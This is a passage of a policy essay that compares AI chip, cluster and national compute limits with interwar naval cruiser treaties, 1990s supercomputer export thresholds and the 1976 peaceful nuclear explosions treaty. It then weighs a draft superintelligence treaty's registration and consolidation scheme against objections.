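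The treaty limited each ship's weight and gun size but set no minimum for armour, so designers also saved weight by using less armour. The first two large French treaty cruisers, *Duquesne* and *Tourville*, had almost none, and the later *Suffren* had only a narrow 50 mm belt over her machinery.

The lack of a total limit was awkward for Britain, which wanted about 70 cruisers to patrol its empire and could not afford that many at the maximum size. If its rivals built 10,000-ton ships, Britain had to choose between having enough cruisers and having cruisers that could fight theirs. A limit on each unit can therefore raise costs for a country that would rather have many small units.

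#### What the 1930 treaty added

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to set total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them at the London conference of 1930. The treaty classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as "heavy" and those with smaller guns as "light". The table combines ship numbers from Naval Gazing (2019) with tonnages from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

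| Cruisers allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

Heavy cruisers were now limited in individual size, number and combined tonnage. Separate categories also made it easier to agree on shares. The United States took more heavy cruisers to escort its battle fleet and Britain took more light ones for patrols, but their overall totals were within 5% of each other. Japan got 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers but 70% in light ones.

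The London treaty (formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) left some room for substitution. A light cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons, so a navy that had used up its heavy cruiser allowance could build equally large ships with more guns of a smaller calibre. The United States built the USS *Brooklyn* this way, with fifteen 6-inch guns. The treaty also restricted carriers of 10,000 tons or less, because the 1922 definition covered only larger ones. But a cruiser with a flight deck did not count as a carrier unless it was designed or adapted exclusively as one. A treaty on AI chips would also have to decide how to classify hardware that has several uses.

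The totals lasted only as long as the members accepted their shares. EBSCO calls the London treaty the last successful naval disarmament treaty of the interwar period, but says its success was short-lived because Japan resented its second-class status. The countries in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule had a similar complaint.

#### How far ships resemble chips

The cruiser race is good evidence that builders shift to building whatever a treaty leaves uncapped, but weaker evidence of how well a cap on total chips would work. The 1930 limits allowed the three navies a total of 45 heavy cruisers, and each took years to build in a shipyard that foreign governments could watch. By contrast, the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

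Navies also couldn't combine two 10,000-ton cruisers into a 20,000-ton battleship, so the limit on each ship did prevent larger cruisers, even while the number of cruisers grew. AI chips are made to work together, so a limit on each chip restrains a builder less than a limit on each ship did.

Finally, warships stayed useful for decades. The 1930 treaty extended the pause in battleship construction by five years, and existing fleets kept most of their value. AI chips lose value within a few years as better ones appear, so a country under a fixed total has to keep replacing its chips to get the most out of its limit, and inspectors would have to track the replacements.

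### Supercomputers and clusters

The United States and Japan began to coordinate their exports of supercomputers in 1984, mainly to keep them out of foreign nuclear weapons and code-breaking programmes. At first they controlled a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold that applied to any computer. This history comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the US Commerce Department commissioned from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC).

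#### How the formula counted processors

The threshold used a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). An exporter first rated each processor by its speed, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers:

rating = operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96).

A processor got full credit for 64-bit operations and two-thirds credit for 32-bit ones. If several processors shared one memory, the exporter counted the fastest in full and each of the others at 75%:

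CTP = rating₁ + 0.75 × (rating₂ + rating₃ + …).

Processors with separate memories got less credit, depending on how many there were and how fast their links were. Computers joined by an ordinary network got no combined rating. Goodman and colleagues called this omission a technicality that avoided the problem without resolving it.

For example, four processors of 1,000 Mtops each in one machine had a CTP of 3,250 Mtops (1,000 + 3 × 750). That was more than twice the threshold of 1,500 Mtops that applied from 1994, so the buyer needed approval and safeguards. Four workstations with one of these processors each, connected by an office network, counted as four separate computers, all under the threshold.

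#### Two ways around the threshold

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues saw a more immediate problem than clusters in a new kind of machine with room for extra processors. A buyer could spend a few hundred thousand dollars or less on a small version below the threshold, then switch it off, plug in more processor boards and restart it. One model, the Cray CS6400, could take up to 64 processors and accept new ones while running. The performance of such machines had grown a hundredfold in the three years since their introduction. Their makers believed they still knew where nearly every unit was, but they could no longer know how powerful each had become.

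Goodman and colleagues therefore asked at what performance a computer becomes impossible to control. They considered its size, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker had sold, the price of the smallest version, and whether dealers stood between the maker and the buyer. They also considered its age, because owners resell old machines and the maker loses track of them. By these criteria, computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops could not be controlled in mid-1995. The legal threshold was about a third of that. They expected the boundary to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

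Goodman and colleagues didn't let clusters set the threshold, although they expected networked systems to remain a problem for the policy. Up to about 16 networked workstations could match a more integrated machine in many applications, especially those that split into independent pieces. But the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a parallel computer, so clusters did poorly on problems such as weather prediction, in which processors must keep exchanging data.

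Countries under the controls were making the same substitution with weaker parts. India bought a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept its scientists from using it. By 1992 Indian engineers had built the Param 8600 from 64 commercially available processors, with a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second. Russia and China also combined many modest processors because their chip industries could not make fast ones. By 1995 ordinary Western machines had overtaken most or all of these projects, so buying a computer was becoming easier than building one. Huawei's 384-chip system is a recent example of combining many modest processors.

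#### Raising the ceiling

*Building on the Basics* (1995) provided much of the basis for the relaxation of export controls that President Clinton announced in October 1995, according to a Georgia Tech page on the study. A follow-up, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), examined whether the original reasons for the controls still held and provided much of the basis for further changes in 1999.

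| Year | Threshold (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because they define a "supercomputer", as in Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The others give the level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China, Russia and India, though the 1996 figure covers only sales to civilian buyers. The 2000 figure is from Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which set a higher limit of 45,000 for a friendlier group of countries. Overall, the ceiling rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years, doubling about every 13 months.

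Officials made these changes without fully assessing the military risks. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the US government had not worked out how particular countries might use such computers for military purposes, or how fast the computers would have to be, except in the case of nuclear weapons.

By the early 2000s clusters had become an ordinary way to get high performance. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, define a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available machines. They report that new desktop computers in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, four to eight times the supercomputer threshold of ten years earlier. The ratings of 16 to 32 such desktops would add up to the 2002 ceiling. Citing a 2001 CSIS commission,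 they also report that clusters could run parts of the software for managing a battlefield, one of the uses the controls were meant to hold back.

#### What the new measure changed

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States followed in April 2006 with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). APP adds up the 64-bit speed of all the processors in a machine, in trillions of operations per second, after multiplying each by a weight:

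APP = weight₁ × speed₁ + weight₂ × speed₂ + …

The new formula gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 to all others. It no longer gives less weight to processors after the first. President Bush told Congress that the formula better separated special-order supercomputers from systems that anyone could buy, according to GAO (2006). A computer built from non-vector processors could now have three times the arithmetic speed of a vector machine with the same rating.

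APP did not close the gap that clusters had opened, because regulators accepted that they could not control commodity hardware and designed APP to focus on other hardware. The 2022 supercomputer rule comes closer to closing it, because it counts all the hardware within a given volume of space, however the owner connects it.

Goodman and colleagues had instead suggested judging a computer by its memory, links and data input as well as its speed. Under their proposal, weakness in one quantity could offset strength in another, so a fast machine with too little memory might still have been exportable. A joint limit doesn't allow this. Their proposal suits a rule meant to deny a buyer one particular application, but for AI clusters it would encourage builders to buy the fast machine and add the missing memory or links later.

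#### How far the 1990s controls resemble chip limits

AI chips are in one respect harder to control than the computers of 1995, because their makers also sell fast networks that join thousands of them. Workstation clusters in 1995 were improvised substitutes for supercomputers, with slow links. A per-machine limit that still somewhat restricted weather modeling then would restrict AI training much less today.

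AI chips are easier to count before they are sold than workstations were. Several companies made workstation processors, and networks of dealers sold the machines, whereas a single manufacturer makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so officials could count them before they spread. The count would still go out of date. Goodman and colleagues wrote that it is easy to know where a dozen units are but virtually impossible to know where tens of thousands are, and one supplier of high-end systems told them that customers removed half of its machines within four years of installation. AI chips exist in the millions and age about as fast.

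The export controls also never limited how much computing power a country could have in total, so they don't show whether such a limit would have worked.

### Nuclear explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Both had also considered using nuclear explosions for civilian projects, such as digging harbours and canals. The State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* says there is no essential difference between a nuclear weapon and a device used for these projects, so a country could have tested a larger weapon by presenting the test as a civilian project. A White House paper of May 1976, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, therefore described the weapons treaty as incomplete without a second one, which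 set the same limit for any single peaceful explosion.

Digging a canal with nuclear explosives requires setting off a row of them at almost the same moment. Seismometers in other countries can't reliably tell the explosions in such a row apart. Without further rules, a country could have announced two side-by-side explosions of 150 kilotons and set off a single 300-kiloton explosion instead.

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) defines a group of explosions by time and distance. Explosions belong to one group if each follows the last within five seconds and if straight lines of at most 40 km each can connect all their locations. These lines can form a chain, so ten explosions in a row, 30 km apart, could be one group 270 km long. Executive Order 14110 similarly defined a computing cluster as machines connected through chains of fast links.

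The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limited each explosion to 150 kilotons and each group of explosions to 1,500 kilotons. If a group's combined yield was 150 kilotons or less, no explosion in it could exceed the individual limit, so there was no need to measure each one. Above 150 kilotons, the treaty allowed a group only if the other side could identify every explosion and determine its yield. The observation rules come from the *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*.

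| Combined yield | What the other side could do under the 1976 rules |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Receive data in advance and use its own distant instruments |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers if both sides thought it appropriate |
| 150 to 500 kilotons | Send observers and measure each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Also set up seismometers around the site |
| Above 1,500 kilotons | Not applicable, because the treaty banned the explosion |

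The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing for NATO allies, describes this as verification in proportion to the possibility of evasion. The seismometers were there because a very large group of explosions could hide an undeclared one. For a group of ten explosions, the other side could send up to 20 people and install up to 15 seismic stations. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its own territory.

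#### Measuring without looking inside

The observers measured each yield without seeing the device. Workers put a sensing cable in the same hole as the explosive, and the observers calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave through the ground. The explosions had to be far enough apart that one did not disturb the measurement of another, so two 150-kiloton explosives in separate holes each had to be at least 53 metres from the other's cable.

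Both sides worried that the equipment might be used to spy or to cheat. The protocol barred observers from looking inside the canister that held the explosive or at any document about its design. If they brought their own instruments, they had to deliver two complete sets in sealed containers. The host country picked the set for the observers to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days, so the observers could not know in advance which set the host might take apart. Inspections of AI data centres would raise the same two worries, and this procedure could work for any device that inspectors wanted to attach to a chip or a network.

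#### How far explosions resemble clusters

Of the three cases, this treaty comes closest to a joint limit on units and clusters. It capped both individual explosions and groups of explosions, and a group could exceed the lower threshold only if each explosion in it could be shown to comply. An AI treaty could similarly allow a large site only if inspectors could confirm that it consisted of separate fixed sets, each under its own limit.

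But nobody has tested the scheme in practice. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, with a new protocol that lowered the yield thresholds to 35 kilotons for inspections and 50 kilotons for on-site measurement. Neither country has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since then, according to *PNE Treaty* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. NTI adds that no one has found significant benefits of such explosions that outweigh the drawbacks. The two governments were regulating something they could easily give up, and governments want AI computing power far more.

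An explosion is also much easier to observe than a training run. It sends a signal through the ground for thousands of kilometres, and for yields above 100 kilotons the protocol required at least 180 days' notice before workers began to place the explosives. A cluster runs day and night inside an ordinary building, and its owner can change within minutes what it computes. Grouping data centres is also harder than grouping explosions. Five seconds and 40 km were enough to define a group of explosions because seismologists knew when signals merge. Data centres thousands of kilometres apart can train one model together, so distance alone is not enough to establish that two sites are separate.

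## Which combinations of levels close which gaps?

The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limited both single explosions and groups of explosions, because a limit on either alone would have been easy to evade. Builders have more ways around a limit on AI hardware. The table shows how well limits on each chip, each cluster and a country's total block seven of them, assuming that every limit covers both arithmetic speed and memory capacity. A method is "open" if a builder can use it freely, "partly open" if it works only with drawbacks or under some versions of the rule, and "closed" if the builder gains nothing from it.

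| Way round the limit | Each chip | Each cluster | Country's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips instead of faster ones | Open: the number of chips has no limit | Closed: every chip in the cluster counts | Closed: every chip in the country counts |
| More memory instead of more arithmetic | Open: extra chips bring extra memory | Partly open: memory bandwidth has no limit | Partly open: memory bandwidth has no limit |
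| More power instead of efficient chips | Open: the builder buys more of the inefficient chips | Closed: arithmetic counts, however much power it takes | Closed: arithmetic counts, however much power it takes |
| More sites instead of larger ones | Open: the rule ignores sites | Partly open: sites can train together but waste arithmetic | Closed: all sites share one allowance |
| More time instead of more speed | Open: the builder can run permitted chips for as long as it likes | Partly open: very long runs stop making sense | Partly open: a long run also takes chips away from customers |
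| Foreign hardware instead of domestic | Partly open: factories outside the agreement can make faster chips | Partly open: depends on whether the host country has joined | Partly open: depends on whose chips count |
| Better software instead of more hardware | Open | Open | Open |

A limit on each chip closes none of the seven gaps. It makes several of them more expensive to exploit, and if it also covers the links between chips, it can keep large numbers of them from working together. But a builder with enough money and a supply of permitted chips can still reach any total amount of computing power.

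A limit on each cluster stops a builder from adding chips to a cluster but not from opening another one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication training raises the risk of "compute structuring", which means dividing work so that each part stays below a threshold. Only the national total closes this gap, because every new site uses up part of the same allowance. But the total alone lets a country put its whole allowance into one cluster, which a cluster limit prevents. The table leaves out this weakness because using the allowance this way breaks no rule.

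### Chips A and B under the three limits

Suppose a treaty applies the earlier limits to chips A and B: 0.5 PFLOP/s per chip; 2 EFLOP/s and 240 TB per site; and 20 EFLOP/s, 3.6 PB and 15 MW per country. The next table shows the fastest fleet for training under each combination of these limits, assuming 40% utilisation and that sites training together waste half their arithmetic.

| Limits in force | Fastest permitted hardware | What binds | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
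|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Any number of chip B | Money and electricity | Depends on the budget |
| Site | Any number of sites with 1,000 of chip A | Site arithmetic | Depends on the number of sites |
| Country | 10,000 of chip A in one cluster | National arithmetic | 145 days |
| Chip and site | Any number of sites with 2,000 of chip B | Site memory | Depends on the number of sites |
| Chip and country | 30,000 of chip B in one cluster | National memory and power | 193 days |
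| Site and country | 10 sites with 1,000 of chip A | Arithmetic at both levels | 290 days |
| All three | 15 sites with 2,000 of chip B | Memory at both levels, national power | 386 days |

The site and country limits do more together than either does alone. With only a site limit, a developer that loses half its arithmetic to slow links can build 20 sites instead of ten and still finish in 145 days. If the country's total chips are also limited, the developer cannot add more and has to accept the loss. With a useful share of arithmetic in Rahman's range of 13 to 87%, the ten sites would take between about 170 days and three years.

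The chip limit changes which of the other limits binds. The site limit allows 120 TB of memory per EFLOP/s and the national limit allows 180 TB. Chips with more memory per EFLOP/s than this reach the memory limits before the arithmetic limits. Chip A has 80 TB per EFLOP/s and chip B has 240 TB, so a country that uses only chip A reaches the arithmetic limits first, while one that uses only chip B never reaches them because the memory limits stop it earlier.

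Once the treaty rules out chip A, the two arithmetic limits no longer affect what a country may build today. Deleting them would still be a mistake, because a manufacturer could release a version of chip B with 60 GB of memory, and a site could then hold 4,000 of these chips and reach 2 EFLOP/s again.

Adding the chip limit to the national one reduces the country's arithmetic capacity by a quarter. It also pushes the country towards hardware that is better at serving users, because 30,000 of chip B have three times the memory bandwidth of 10,000 of chip A. That may suit a treaty meant to slow training without disrupting existing services, but a country could choose the same fleet without a chip limit.

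A small country cap can also make a cluster threshold redundant. The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocation of 49,901 H100s had a combined capacity of about half the 10^20 operations per second at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster to be reported. A country with only its allocation could have put every chip in one cluster and stayed below a threshold of that size.

### What each layer is for

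In a treaty with several layers, the definition of a chip determines what officials count, the cluster threshold determines which sites they inspect, and the total determines how much hardware may exist. A gap in the definition carries over into the other layers. For example, the US remote-access rule does not cover chips just below the 3A090 thresholds.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, has the most complete layered design. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be registered. Within 120 days, each country would submit the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving a chip. Broken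 chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could write off working chips as scrap.

#### Consolidation

The draft would require registered chips to be in monitored facilities and calls the process of getting them there consolidation. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had fitted them with cameras and other equipment. Owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. An appendix to the draft gives a timetable.

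| Deadline | Clusters, in H100-equivalents | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Inspectors go to the sites and stop chips from leaving |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Officials use sales records and interview people who build data centres |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Clusters below 1,000 move to secure sites, with inspectors accompanying major transfers |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Officials look for the remaining small clusters |

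The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but two years looks more realistic. Satellites are no use for finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, so the drafters would rely on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, and undercover operations against smugglers to find those. They expect most chips to be registered early, even if most clusters are not, because a few large sites hold most of the computing power.

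Factories would send new chips straight to registered sites. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules, and even a sale between members would need the agreement of the treaty's executive council, which would start with only the United States and China. The drafters worry that a country could join, build up its own chip factories and then leave.

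#### A treaty without a national total

The draft treaty relies on continuous monitoring at the registered sites rather than a limit on how many chips a country may have. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The executive council could also choose to cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth.

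This is the right choice for the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The drafters calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass it in less than three hours. On the same assumptions, a country limited to 20 EFLOP/s would pass it in about 14 hours. No national limit on total computing power that a large country might accept would make a run of this size slow.

A cap on a country's total computing power matters more for larger runs and for a country that leaves the agreement. At 40% utilisation, a country that left with a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, while one with 20 EFLOP/s would need four years. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its covered clusters, but the drafters point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions. They also mention stronger measures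 not in the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

Leaving out a national total has the advantage that the treaty doesn't have to settle which country a chip counts toward. If Malaysia were a member, a Chinese company renting chips there would be using a monitored site, and inspectors would apply the same rules to every customer. The draft would also let companies from non-member states rent chips under those rules. Countries outside the treaty that have their own hardware remain a problem, and against them the draft offers only export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

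### Schemes built on the speed of a cluster

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* both propose limits on training compute and computing speed. Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP is 1,000 times the draft treaty's, and his speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is more than 6,000 times the treaty's cluster threshold.

In Aguirre's example, the US government would first ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and could end the pause if they refused. US licensing would follow within about a year. The condition on US-made chips would cover few foreign developers, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

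Unlike a speed limit, a cap on total computation can't be evaded by training for longer or spreading the run over more sites, because the total FLOP stays the same. Enforcing the cap requires a way to count the FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* proposes chips that stop after a licensed amount of work until the licence is renewed, speed limits enforced by letting chips connect only to approved partners, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari puts on-chip metering and proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviews.

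Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to find and watch the sites. With a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, they would be looking for sites of about 100 MW, which satellites can find. A developer might avoid inspection by training a prohibited model across many smaller sites of, say, 20 MW each. There is little evidence that this kind of low-communication training works at 10^27 FLOP, so a high threshold is easier to defend today than it may be in a few years.

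### The costs of a low threshold

#### Universities and small firms

Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, but some universities and start-ups do. A group with three H100 servers in one building would have to register them and, because its cluster has fewer than 1,000 chips, send them to someone else's data centre. The draft treaty would allow governments to pay for the chips or subsidise the electricity. In the United States, the government might have to seize some of the chips through eminent domain, with compensation.

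The rules on training could be a heavier burden than the move. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit all code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s pass 10^22 FLOP after about a week, so the rules would cover much ordinary academic work. The draft allows exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

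Lower thresholds affect many more owners. Pilz and Heim estimate that 20 to 30 times as many data centres worldwide exceed 0.1 MW as exceed 10 MW, though most of them do not run AI. A treaty body could exempt more small owners by setting the threshold at 1,000 H100-equivalents, but a developer would then need far fewer unregistered sites for a prohibited run.

#### Military sites

A cluster threshold requires governments to disclose where their hardware is. This is awkward for armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose data centres may exceed 16 H100-equivalents even if they have nothing to do with AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that some states may refuse to include these sites, and that states which foresee a ban may stockpile chips to keep some outside it. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty.

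The draft treaty would give sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, and it acknowledges that other members may think this unfair. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, offers a precedent, since the two sides gave each other the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. But the draft also presents consolidation as a way to make data centres easier to disable if a country breaks out of the treaty, and military planners will recognise that a register of sites could be used to choose targets.

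Inspectors could use a national total to work out the most chips a country's armed forces could hold, without entering military sites or knowing their addresses. If factory and import records showed that the country had received two million chips, and inspectors counted 1.9 million at civilian sites, the armed forces could hold at most 100,000. This only works if the records are complete, and it wouldn't reveal how the armed forces used their chips.

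#### Thresholds that have to keep falling

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold weaker each year. The draft treaty assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to 60 times. The table below shows how long a threshold would last if a treaty body lowered it at the same rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | From 16 H100-equivalents to one | From 10^20 FLOP/s to 16 H100-equivalents |
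|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| 60 times | 8 months | 2 years |

The range is too wide to plan around, though a high threshold clearly takes longer to reach ordinary users. But it is weaker from the start, because it permits much more capable models.

Lowering the threshold would also be a political problem. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

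The draft restricts research on algorithms, low-communication training and more efficient AI chips. These bans address the bottom row of the first table, which no hardware limit can, but they are the hardest part of the plan to enforce. The drafters would interview researchers and track where they work, and they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Barnett warns that the bans would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could repair subverted hardware monitoring.

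### Would this mean controlling all computing?

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) treats AI as a set of computing applications that depend on devices, networks, data and software together, not as a separate thing for governments to regulate. On this view, governing AI means controlling chip production, cloud companies, the internet, data and software all at once. Mueller argues that most proposals of this kind are either infeasible or require an extraordinary concentration of power, and that they threaten free expression and competition.

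The usual reply is that training a frontier model is easy to tell apart from ordinary computing. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argues that training one takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, too many to buy or use unnoticed, and that only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Officials can therefore regulate this hardware without affecting laptops, phones or most servers.

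That reply works for a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, but much less well for the draft treaty, which covers most of Mueller's list. The treaty includes controls on chip production, monitoring of data centres, limits on training methods and oversight of researchers. It doesn't clearly separate AI chips from other chips, and it would restrict sales to non-members of any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. The drafters concede that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

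So Mueller's objection is a good description of where a low threshold leads if research continues. It is weaker against a high threshold, because a treaty that inspects a few hundred very large sites controls little of the world's computing. He could answer that governments rarely give up a power once they have it, and that a threshold that has to fall every year would give them a recurring reason to extend that power.

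### Would limits on use do more?

Another objection is that a treaty should limit what people do with chips, since that is where the danger comes from. A cap on hardware applies equally to a weather service and an AI company, and it fails once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB and fit in the memory of 13 H100s, too few to require registration under the draft treaty.

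Ansari describes a lighter limit on use, proposed by Egan and Heim, in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. He also reports that software for recognising training is less accurate when a developer splits the work among several providers.

Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that if governments can hardly contain a dangerous model after training, they have to stop the training, which is easiest to do at the large clusters it needs. His argument weakens if developers can make existing models much more capable by running them for longer, although he expects that doing this at very large scale would still need big clusters.

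In practice, limits on use also depend on limits on hardware. Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is, and the owner of an unregistered chip can decline to install monitoring software. The draft treaty combines the two kinds of limit by letting inspectors slow the connections between chips, so that a site could serve users but not train large models. An inspector can check the speed of a cable much more easily than a log of computations. But the treaty bases this limit on the algorithms of 2025, and low-communication training is designed to work over slow connections.

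A limit on use can also be broken faster than a limit on hardware. An operator can switch from serving customers to training within minutes, while a country that wants to double its computing power has to buy or make the chips first, which gives other governments time to notice. A treaty that limited only use would therefore need continuous monitoring, and any government that expected the monitoring to fail would also want a cap on hardware.
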